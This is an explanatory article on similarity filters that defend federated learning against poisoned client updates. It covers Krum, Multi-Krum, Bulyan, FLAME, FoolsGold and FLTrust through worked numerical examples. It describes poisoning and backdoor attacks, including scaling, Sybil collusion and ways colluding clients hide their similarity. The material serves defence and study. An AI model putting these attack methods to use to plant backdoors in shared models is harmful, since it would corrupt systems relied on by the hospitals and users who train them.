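# Similarity filters against poisoned updates in federated learning: cosine similarity and Wasserstein distance

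## What problem do similarity filters solve?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, each train the model on their own data and send a central server only the change in the model's parameters. The server combines these changes into a new shared model. Because the server cannot see the data or the training, a client can send a harmful change as easily as a useful one, and a few such clients can spoil the model for everybody. Similarity filters are defences in which the server compares the changes with one another, or with a reference it trusts, and then excludes those that look anomalous or gives them less weight.

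The best-known deployments of federated learning run on phones. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that Google uses it for every production language model in Gboard, its Android keyboard, that learns from user data. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, give Apple's Siri and QuickType keyboard as further examples. Organisations also federate with one another. Deutsche Telekom's company announcement *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes networks run by the firm Apheris, one joining several hospitals with data from more than 50,000 patients and another joining nine pharmaceutical companies. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, report that three US nuclear security laboratories have trained models on proprietary data spread across their sites. But Kuo, Yadav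 and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federation between organisations and found that adoption is still limited, partly because the organisations struggle to trust one another.

### One round of training

Most later work starts from the procedure that McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, laid out. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

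1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model, a vector of parameters w.
2. Each chosen client i starts from w and trains on its own data for one or more passes, using stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on a batch of examples). It ends with a local model wᵢ.
3. The client sends back its update, gᵢ = wᵢ − w.
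4. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns all the updates into one change g, and adds that change to the global model.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client i has nᵢ training examples and the clients in the round have N between them, then

g = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) gᵢ  and  w ← w + g.

A client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. Because the weights nᵢ / N add up to one, the new global model is also the weighted average of the local models, so sending models or updates gives the same result. Some versions multiply g by a global learning rate before adding it.

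McMahan and colleagues built FedAvg to cope with clients whose data differ. One person's phone, for example, holds that person's messages and photographs, which are not a fair sample of everybody's. If someone dealt the training examples out to the clients at random, the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed), and a model's expected error on any one client's data would equal its error on the whole. With non-IID data, the clients' datasets come from different distributions, and the error on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall error. This matters a good deal for filters because each client pulls the model towards its own data, so honest updates differ from one another.

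Those differences are often the reason for federating. In one experiment Kotevska and colleagues describe, four supercomputers fine-tuned a language model on chemistry problems. The researchers split the data by task, so one site had mostly reaction chemistry and another property prediction. Over eight rounds, the global model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it consistently did better than any site's local model. If the server had excluded the site with the most unusual update, it would presumably have lost part of that gain.

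McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the practical issues of a deployed system but left them outside the scope of their work. The FedAvg formula places no limits on the update gᵢ.

### How one client moves an average

A small example with six clients shows this weakness, and the same clients are used later to explain the filters. Suppose the model has only two parameters, so each update is a point in the plane, and all clients have the same number of training examples. Clients A, B, C and D are honest and hold similar data. Their updates are (1.0, 0.1), (0.9, 0), (1.1, −0.1) and (0.8, 0.3). Client E is also honest but has unusual data, and its update is (0.2, 1.0). Client M is malicious and sends (−3, −0.5).

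The mean of the five honest updates is (0.80, 0.26). With M included, it falls to about (0.17, 0.13). The global model still moves in a roughly useful direction, but the step is a quarter as long and points about 21 degrees away from the honest mean.

M was being modest. Suppose that M wants the server to take exactly the opposite of the honest step, (−0.80, −0.26). The six updates must then add up to six times that vector, (−4.8, −1.56). The honest ones add up to (4.0, 1.3), so M sends the difference, (−8.8, −2.86), and the server's average comes out as M wished. The same subtraction works for any target. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result: if the server computes any weighted sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with fixed non-zero weights, one client can make the result equal any vector U by sending

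gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Changing the weights therefore helps only if the server sets the attacker's weight to zero, which requires knowing which client is the attacker. The attacker must know the other updates to produce U exactly, but without that knowledge it can still send a vector large enough to dominate them.

An attacker can also exploit FedAvg's weights, because they depend on dataset sizes that the clients themselves report. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a client claims to have a large dataset. If five honest clients hold 100 examples each and a sixth claims 4,500, the sixth gets nine tenths of the weight and can dominate the round without an unusually large update.

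A Byzantine client is one that may send any update, whether through malice or failure. The term comes from distributed computing, where it covers stalled processes and faulty machines as well as attackers.

### Kinds of poisoning

Attacks differ in where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's training data and then lets training run as usual. In the simplest case, label flipping, the attacker might relabel pictures of cars as planes, and the model learns the wrong labels. The attack does not need many clients. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in which 4% of the clients flipped labels and recall on the attacked class (the share of its examples that the model recognises) dropped by 10%.

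In model poisoning, the attacker can send any vector as its update, including one that no training run would produce. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) point out in *FLTrust* that every data-poisoning attack also produces a poisoned update, so a defence that examines updates has at least a chance against both. They cite earlier findings that model poisoning does more damage than data poisoning. Crude model poisoning may also be easier to spot, because a client that runs the standard training code on bad data tends to send an update of ordinary length.

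Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. In the strong versions, the attacker uses optimisation to search for the malicious updates that, under the server's aggregation rule, push the aggregate furthest in the direction opposite to the one it would otherwise take. An operator will usually notice that the model does worse on any reasonable test, even if the culprit is hard to find.

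A backdoor attack makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small logo in the corner of an image. On other inputs, the model works normally. Researchers measure the attack by its success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that get the chosen answer. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, note that the attack is difficult to identify because the poisoned model's performance on clean inputs stays mostly unchanged. Testing the global model on ordinary data after each round therefore will not expose it.

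Backdoors usually combine both methods of interference. In the scaling attack that Cao and colleagues describe, a malicious client adds examples with the trigger and the false label to its training data. In a group of six clients, averaging would reduce the resulting update to a sixth of its strength, so the client multiplies it by a factor much larger than one before sending it. This makes the attack effective but also makes the update conspicuously long.

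### The usual threat model

Papers on similarity filters mostly agree on what the attacker can do. The attacker controls some of the clients, either by compromising real ones or by registering fake ones, which is called a Sybil attack. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats the Sybil attack as a prominent form of collusion. Malicious clients may send anything and may coordinate with one another, but how much they know varies. In the weaker setting, they know their own data and updates, the loss function and the learning rate. In the stronger setting, they also know every honest client's data and update and the server's aggregation rule. Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, as do Cao and colleagues in their tests.

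Similarity filters assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. A server that only compares clients with each other needs some limit of this kind. If six of ten clients send one kind of update and four send another, the comparison doesn't show which group is honest, so the server has to accept the larger group. FLTrust gets around this limit by giving the server a small clean dataset of its own. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) states the limit slightly more loosely, as at most half.

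The server is honest, meaning it applies the aggregation rule as announced and does not work with the attacker. Lesaignoux and colleagues do not assume this, so their server must publish cryptographic proofs that it ran its cosine filter correctly.

Finally, the filters assume that the server receives each client's update in readable form and nothing else from the client's training, so it cannot look at the data or check which code ran. This assumption does not always hold. Google's earlier system, as Daly and colleagues explain, used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that limits what the server can learn from any single upload. This protects users, but a filter needs the individual updates, and Lesaignoux and colleagues note that running distance computations and comparisons under encryption takes a lot of computing resources. In Google's new production system, phones upload encrypted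 training data, and approved programs compute the gradients inside protected server hardware. A dishonest phone could still upload bad data, but it no longer computes the update, so it cannot tamper with it. The filters therefore fit best where clients train locally and the server can read their updates, which is more typical of a group of hospitals than of Google's phones.

### Distance and angle

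To say that an update looks anomalous, the server needs a measure of how far apart two vectors are. Two measures do most of the work. The Euclidean distance between updates x and y is the length of the straight line from one to the other:

‖x − y‖ = √( Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)² ),

where k runs over the model's parameters. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = ( Σₖ xₖyₖ ) / ( ‖x‖ ‖y‖ ),

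with ‖x‖ for the length of x. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus this value.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree badly. Suppose client A multiplied its update by ten and sent (10, 1) instead of (1.0, 0.1). The cosine similarity between the two versions is exactly 1, while the Euclidean distance is about 9. A filter that checks only the angle would let the inflated update through, so such filters need a separate control on length.

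For the six clients, with A as the point of comparison, the values are these:

| Client | Update | Length | Distance from A | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| B, honest | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| C, honest | (1.1, −0.1) | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| D, honest | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| E, honest, unusual data | (0.2, 1.0) | 1.02 | 1.20 | 0.29 |
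| M, malicious | (−3, −0.5) | 3.04 | 4.04 | −1.00 |

Real updates have far more coordinates, but the formulas stay the same. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, each update to a simple digit-recognition network is a vector of 199,210 numbers, one per parameter. The early filter Krum adds up squared Euclidean distances, FLTrust uses cosines, and FedInv compares distributions of reconstructed data using the Wasserstein distance.

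Whatever measure they use, similarity filters assume that poisoned updates lie apart from honest ones. There is some reason to believe this, since an attacker who wants the model to do something the honest clients' data would not teach it has to push the parameters somewhere those clients would not. The assumption also depends on honest updates being close to one another. They are in the setting that Blanchard and colleagues analysed, where all honest workers sample from the same data and their vectors scatter around one true gradient, but this isn't guaranteed when federated clients have non-IID data. The assumption also leaves open how poisoned updates differ from honest ones. FoolsGold, a defence that Xie and colleagues review, is based on the observation that malicious clients with a common goal send updates more alike than those of honest clients, so it reduces the influence of updates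 that resemble each other too closely.

In the table, M is far from all the others, and most rules would catch it. E is harder to judge. A server that rejects updates more than 2 away from A removes M and keeps E, but with a limit of 1 it removes both. The six vectors alone don't show that E is honest.

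## How does a server exclude a client by pairwise distance?

The last example set limits of 1 and 2 on each update's distance from client A's, but a real server doesn't know that A is honest. It can instead measure the distance between every pair of updates and look for those with close neighbours. It needs no data of its own to do this.

### Krum

The simplest rule is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends a vector so distant that it pulls the mean of all the updates away from the honest ones. The other sends that mean, which always has the smallest sum of squared distances. Suppose a seventh client joins the six as M's accomplice. If M sends (−30, 0) and the accomplice sends (−4.33, 0.22), the accomplice's update is the mean of all seven, and the rule selects it.

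The server can also examine every group of n − f updates and trust the most compact one, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious clients the server is meant to withstand. This resists distant updates better, but it is far too slow, since 100 clients with f = 10 give about 17 trillion groups.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, combines the two ideas at a reasonable cost:

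1. The server computes the squared Euclidean distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update gᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up their squared distances. The sum is the update's score, s(i) = Σⱼ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², where j runs over those neighbours only.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and discards all the others.

With six clients and f = 1, each score counts three neighbours. The squared distances and scores are:

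| | A | B | C | D | E | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.45 | 16.36 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.02 | – | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.49 | 15.46 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 | 2.02 | 16.97 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.25 | – | 0.85 | 15.08 | 0.43 |
| E | 1.45 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 0.85 | – | 12.49 | 3.79 |
| M | 16.36 | 15.46 | 16.97 | 15.08 | 12.49 | – | 43.03 |

A has the lowest score, so the global model moves by (1.0, 0.1). M's distance from the others no longer affects the honest clients' scores, because none of them counts M among its three nearest neighbours. The trick with the accomplice fails too, because with seven clients and f = 2, each score still counts three neighbours. A's score stays at 0.15, while the accomplice's is about 75.

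The running time grows with n²(d + log n), where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. Doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the running time, but doubling the number of parameters only doubles it.

### What Krum guarantees

The theorem that Blanchard and colleagues prove compares Krum's output with the true gradient, the vector that an honest client would send on average. Call it u, and let s be the typical distance of an honest vector from u (the root of the mean squared distance, which they write as √d·σ). The theorem has three conditions:

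1. The honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution with mean u.
2. The number of clients satisfies n > 2f + 2.
3. The honest vectors scatter little compared with the length of u, so that η·s < ‖u‖, where

η = √( 2 ( n − f + [ f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

If these hold, the expected output of Krum satisfies

E[Krum] · u ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖u‖² > 0, with sin α = η·s / ‖u‖.

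So on average, the chosen vector has a positive component along the true gradient, whatever the f malicious clients send. The theorem also bounds how much the output fluctuates, which is necessary to prove convergence.

The proof must cover the case where Krum selects a malicious vector, which can happen only if that vector's score is no higher than any honest vector's. Each honest vector's neighbourhood excludes f + 1 other vectors. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest and lies further away than all the neighbours. Each distance in an honest vector's score is therefore no greater than some distance between two honest vectors, even when the neighbour is malicious. The second condition ensures that every neighbourhood, including that of the selected vector, contains at least one honest vector. A malicious vector that Krum selects must therefore be close to the honest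 vectors.

The third condition is strict. For n = 6 and f = 1, η is √17, or about 4.1, so honest vectors can typically differ from u by no more than a quarter of its length. With 100 clients and f = 10, η is about 21 and the limit falls below 5%. In the example, updates A to D scatter by about 0.19 around their mean, within the limit of 0.23. Adding E, which comes from an honest client with unusual data, raises the scatter to 0.50 and lowers the limit to 0.20, so the theorem no longer applies. Clients can reduce the scatter by computing each gradient on a larger batch, since averaging over b examples divides the random part of the deviation by √b, but this doesn't reduce differences that arise because clients' data come from different distributions.

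The theorem doesn't guarantee that the selected update is honest or free of backdoors, since a vector can carry a backdoor while pointing roughly along the true gradient. It also doesn't guarantee that training reaches a good model. Near a minimum the gradient shrinks while the scatter remains, so the third condition eventually fails. Under further assumptions about the loss and the learning rate, Blanchard and colleagues prove only that the model reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, with ‖u‖ no larger than about η·s. Their analysis also assumes that each client sends one unbiased gradient estimate per round, whereas FedAvg clients train for many steps before sending an update.

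*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound under weaker conditions for a slightly altered Krum, which leaves out the f furthest vectors instead of f + 1, so each score counts one more neighbour. For any f below n/2, and whether or not the clients' data are alike, the squared distance between this version's output and the honest mean is at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors, where κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). For the six clients, κ is 7.5 and the bound allows an error of about 1.4, which is more than the length of the honest mean. The actual error is much smaller. With a fourth neighbour in each score, D is selected with a score of 1.28, against 1.60 for A, and its update (0.8, 0.3) is almost the same as the honest mean of (0.80, 0.26).

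### Keeping more than one update

Krum keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, if the server keeps four updates, it averages A to D and gets (0.95, 0.075). This excludes M but also E, so the average points about 13 degrees away from the honest mean. If the server keeps five, it excludes only M and gets the honest mean.

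The usual choice is m = n − f, which here is five. This requires the server to know f, which it rarely does. In the reviews NeurIPS released, one reviewer of the Krum paper called this setting "a strongly omniscient choice" and asked for results with other values of m. With a cautious estimate of f = 2, the server would keep four of the six updates and drop E again. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses aggregation rules, including Krum, that use an estimate of f.

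Multi-Krum has two versions. In the preprint, Blanchard and colleagues select one update, remove it, recompute all the scores and repeat. They sketch a proof of resilience for large n, on the condition that 2f + 2 < n − m. With six clients and f = 1, this permits only m = 1. If the server went on to pick a fourth update, only three would be left and each score would count zero neighbours, so every score would be zero. The other version, used in the example above, computes the scores once and takes the m updates with the lowest scores. The preprint left this version's resilience as an open question. *Byzantine Machine Learning* now claims the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, with error bounds never worse than Krum's and better in realistic settings. Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum because it performed better in experiments, and the federated-learning framework Flower includes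 an implementation (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*).

### Bulyan

In a model with millions of parameters, an update can be badly wrong in just one coordinate while its Euclidean distance from other updates still looks normal. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan, which adds a check on each coordinate.

*FedGraM* (2025) describes the procedure in two stages. First, the server repeatedly runs a rule such as Krum, each time moving the update closest to the rule's output into a selected set, until the set holds θ = n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the θ selected values and averages the β = θ − 2f values closest to that median. A malicious update that survives the first stage therefore cannot contribute an extreme value to any parameter.

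Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating even one malicious client requires at least seven clients. Suppose a seventh client joins the six and the first stage selects A, B, C, D and E, whose first coordinates are 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The second stage finds the median, 0.9, and averages the three values nearest to it (0.8, 0.9 and 1.0), which gives 0.9. A plain average of all five would give 0.8. E passes the first stage, but the second stage discards its value for this parameter. This limits the damage from outliers that pass the first stage, but it also removes unusual values from honest clients.

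### Clustering by angle

Other filters compare directions. They compute the cosine distance between every pair of updates, arrange these distances in a matrix and run a clustering algorithm on it. If most clients are honest and their updates point in similar directions, the largest cluster should be theirs. For the six clients the matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
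| A | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.97 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.98 |
| E | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0 | 1.35 |
| M | 2.00 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.35 | 0 |

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), a defence against backdoors, is the main example of this approach. Earlier filters split the updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller one, which removes honest clients whenever there is no attack. An attacker can also exploit this method by having some clients send random decoys. The decoys form the smaller cluster, and the backdoored updates end up in the larger one with those from honest clients.

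FLAME uses the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions, doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can leave points unassigned. Nguyen and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1, so that only a majority can form a cluster, and the server rejects every update outside it. Malicious updates don't have to resemble one another to be rejected, so the number of backdoors the attacker plants doesn't matter. With six clients, the minimum is four. A to D form the cluster, and the server rejects both M and E.

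The paper's text describes comparing updates, but its pseudocode passes the full local models to the distance function. The difference matters because all local models contain the same global model w, so when w is long compared with the updates, the angles between local models become very small.

Clustering by angle ignores length, so FLAME adds a second step, clipping. The server takes the median length of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens any longer update to that length without changing its direction. Here the median is about 1.01, and the server shortens only C among the four accepted updates. Clipping matters more if M sends (10, 1), the inflated copy of A's update from the earlier example. The server then shortens it to about (1.0, 0.1). As long as most clients are honest, the attacker can't push the median beyond the range of honest lengths. Unlike a fixed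 limit, the median also falls as the updates shrink during training. After clipping, the server averages the accepted updates with equal weights and ignores the dataset sizes that clients report.

In the third step, the server adds random Gaussian noise to the new global model to wash out whatever backdoors remain. The method comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide the influence of any single record. With S for the clipping limit, the standard deviation of the noise is

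σ = (S / ε) · √( 2 ln(1.25 / δ) ),

where ε and δ are the usual privacy parameters, and smaller values mean more noise. Nguyen and colleagues present a proof that this amount removes backdoors, but part of it is a proof only for linear models, and it relies on an approximation that ties a model's sensitivity to S. For neural networks the evidence is experimental.

One experiment shows the benefit of combining clustering, clipping and noise. In it, 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, trained a detector of attacks on household devices. Noise alone brought the attack success rate to zero only at σ = 0.10, which cut accuracy on normal traffic to 54.2%. After clustering, σ = 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. With clipping added, the same σ stopped the backdoor and accuracy was 100%.

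The FLAME team also compared FLAME with older rules under an attack called constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker trains a backdoored model to stay close to honest ones and then enlarges the update. FLAME reduced the attack success rate to zero on all three datasets (Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 images and device traffic), while with Krum it was 100% on all three. Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.7%, compared with 91.9% for FLAME. The team ran these tests itself, using its own versions of the rival defences. FLAME reduced accuracy under some other attacks. Against a backdoor that targets rare inputs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.3%, five points lower than with no defence.

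One test of FLAME used 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that the malicious updates filled the gap between the honest cluster and the obvious outliers. The clustering step rejected no malicious clients, and the reported rates imply that it rejected about 80 of the 120 honest ones. (The paper's "true positive rate" is the share of rejected clients that were malicious.) With clustering alone, the attack succeeded every time. The full system still kept the attack success rate at zero, though most of the updates it accepted were malicious. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise, and argue that malicious updates this close to honest ones have less effect. FLAME's overall results are therefore not good evidence that its filter works.

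The defence in *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) keeps FLAME's rule that a cluster must contain at least half the clients. It first compresses the parameters to fewer dimensions, on the grounds that cosine similarity becomes less reliable in high dimensions. It doesn't rely on clustering alone, since some malicious models may remain in the accepted cluster. DeepSight also clusters clients, but mainly by how their updates change the model's output layer.

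### FoolsGold and the opposite logic

Krum and FLAME treat closeness between updates as a sign of honesty, but FoolsGold treats it as a sign of collusion. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it for Sybil attacks, where the attacker can register enough fake clients to outnumber the honest ones and defeat a majority rule. Over many rounds, the fake clients' updates should still be more alike than the honest clients' updates, because the fake clients share a goal while each honest client has its own data.

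In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far, since a single round's update depends too much on which examples the client happened to draw.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these totals, giving most weight to the parameters of the output layer that matter most to the model's predictions.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client. If client i's highest value is lower than client j's, the server scales down i's similarity to j by the ratio of the two. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning, and it protects honest clients that happen to resemble an attacker.
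4. It gives each client a weight of one minus its highest remaining similarity, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It pushes the weights towards the extremes with the formula α ← κ( ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5 ), cutting off the result at 0 and 1. With κ = 1, any weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and any weight above about 0.62 becomes 1.

The server then adds up the updates, each multiplied by its weight. It doesn't need an estimate of f.

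FoolsGold fails badly on the six clients in a single round with both parameters counted equally. A, B, C and D each have a similarity of about 0.97 or more with another client, so all four get a weight of zero. M doesn't resemble any other client and keeps its full weight. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold isn't meant for this situation. An attacker with one client has no other client to resemble, and FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker in their tests.

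FoolsGold does far better in the situation it was built for. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit. Two fake clients holding 1s labelled as 7s outnumbered the one honest client with correctly labelled 1s, and the undefended model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s. Multi-Krum performed poorly even when given the exact number of attackers. It removed honest clients because their updates were widely scattered, while the fake ones were close together. FoolsGold still stopped the attack when 990 of 1,000 clients were fake.

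Closeness can therefore be a sign of honesty or collusion, depending on whether honest clients or the attacker's clients resemble each other more. Krum and FLAME's clustering need honest updates to be close together and in the majority, as they might be among vetted hospitals with similar patients. FoolsGold suits open systems where honest clients' data differ a great deal and one attacker runs many copies of a client. It also needs each class to appear in at least one honest client's data.

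The evidence conflicts on how much honest clients must differ. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and attack success rates stayed below 1%. They argue that random sampling makes honest updates differ even when the data are alike. But Nguyen and colleagues found that FoolsGold stopped the backdoor on Reddit, where each client had a different user's posts, and failed on CIFAR-10, where clients held random samples of the same images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy fell to 52.3%. The two teams used different attacks and models, so neither result refutes the other. Still, Fung and colleagues ran most of their tests without the history of past updates. Adding up updates over many rounds averages out the random differences between clients with similar data, which would presumably make honest clients look more like colluders.

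Attackers can also hide their similarity. Two fake clients can add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. This defeated FoolsGold when it compared all parameters. Comparing only the most important parameters, fewer than 10% of the total, stopped the attack, but at around 1% honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell. An attacker can also send poison only in rounds when the fake clients' histories look different enough. With a very strict limit on similarity, Fung and colleagues estimate that this takes at least ten fake clients for each honest client whose data oppose the attack. Running that many clients takes a lot of resources, but it is possible where registration is free.

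As with Krum, the number of comparisons in FoolsGold grows with the square of the number of clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies the memory needed to store updates as another obstacle to using FoolsGold at scale. With 50 clients, Fung and colleagues measured a running time of less than 1.5 seconds for the whole algorithm.

A server can also use the two approaches together. Fung and colleagues tested a digit classifier against five colluding clients and, at the same time, a lone attacker that sent the same harmful vector in every round. Multi-Krum with f = 1 failed to stop the colluders and FoolsGold failed to stop the lone attacker, but using both filters stopped both attacks.

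## How does FLTrust compare clients with an update the server trusts?

Krum, FLAME and FoolsGold compare clients only with one another, so each has to assume something about which clients will send similar updates. Cao and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit these assumptions because the server has no root of trust. Any client could be malicious, and the server has only the updates themselves to judge which clients to trust.

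Their evidence comes from untargeted attacks that some of the same researchers had designed earlier, each optimised against a particular aggregation rule. The Krum attack raised Krum's error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 0.10 to 0.90, which is no better than guessing. In that test, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. When the clients' data differed, 10% malicious clients were enough. These results don't contradict Krum's theorem, which requires honest updates to scatter by less than 3% of the true gradient's length when there are 100 clients and f = 20. Updates computed on batches of 32 images presumably scatter more.

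In FLTrust, the server collects a small, clean training set for the task, called the root dataset, and trains on it in every round, as a client would, to produce its own reference update. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset, and that a company training a digit classifier could pay people to label some digits.

### The algorithm

In each round:

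1. Each client i receives the global model w and returns its update gᵢ, as in FedAvg.
2. The server trains w on the root dataset, with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate as the clients. The result is the server update g₀.
3. The server gives each client a trust score, the cosine similarity between its update and g₀, with negative values set to zero:

   TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)).

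4. It rescales each client's update to the length of g₀:

   ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ.

5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and applies the result with a global learning rate α:

   g = Σᵢ TSᵢ ḡᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ  and  w ← w + αg.

The score guards against attackers who change an update's direction, and the rescaling guards against those who inflate its length. Dataset sizes don't appear in the formula, so a client gains nothing by claiming to have more data. The server computes only one cosine per client, whereas Krum needs a distance for every pair of clients.

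Suppose the root dataset gives the server update (1, 0) for the six example clients. The scores and weights are then:

| Client | Cosine with (1, 0) | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1.00, 0.10) | 24% |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1.00, 0) | 24% |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | (1.00, −0.09) | 24% |
| D | 0.94 | 0.94 | (0.94, 0.35) | 23% |
| E, honest, unusual data | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.20, 0.98) | 5% |
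| M, malicious | −0.99 | 0 | (−0.99, −0.16) | 0% |

The weighted average is about (0.95, 0.13), which points about 10 degrees away from the honest mean of (0.80, 0.26). Multi-Krum's average is slightly further away, at 13 degrees, when it keeps four updates. FLTrust excludes a client only if the angle between its update and the server's is 90 degrees or more, so E stays in, but with 5% of the weight instead of the 20% it would have in an equal average of the honest clients.

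Setting negative scores to zero prevents opposing updates from distorting the server's average. Otherwise, M's score would be −0.99. Multiplying M's backward update by this score would turn it around, but the negative score would also shrink the sum of scores that the server divides by, and the step would grow to about (1.55, 0.22). With enough opposing updates, the sum would fall below zero and the model would move backwards.

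Step 4 also lengthens short updates. It lengthens D's update from 0.85 to 1, and it would enlarge an update of (0.01, 0.005) about 90 times. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so enlarging them reduces the influence of malicious ones. But a client whose data the model already fits well may send a short update that is mostly random variation, and FLTrust would enlarge that too.

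Cao and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time. They used a version of MNIST in which about half of each client's images show one digit. The table gives the resulting error rates:

| Version | No attack | Krum attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
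| Long updates shortened, short ones left alone | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Server update averaged in, with a score of 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Training on the root dataset only | 0.21 | – | – | – |

FLTrust needs to clip the scores and shorten long updates. Lengthening short updates is hard to justify, since it changes the error by at most 0.01. FLTrust also works better when the server leaves its own update out of the average, because the server's 100 examples represent the task less well than the clients' combined data. With a score of 1, the server update can outweigh the updates of many honest clients.

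### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues used six datasets. Five contain images, and the sixth, HAR, contains motion-sensor readings from the phones of 30 real users. A fifth of the clients were malicious. The researchers drew the root dataset's 100 examples at random from the same pool as the clients' data. Clients took one gradient step per round instead of the many steps of ordinary FedAvg.

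The attacks were label flipping, the Krum attack, a similar attack designed for rules that take medians or trimmed means, the scaling backdoor attack, and an adaptive attack designed for FLTrust. MNIST-0.1 is the version of MNIST with IID data and MNIST-0.5 the version used in the previous table. The figures are error rates, and "worst" means the highest under any of the five attacks:

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst | Krum, worst |
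|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
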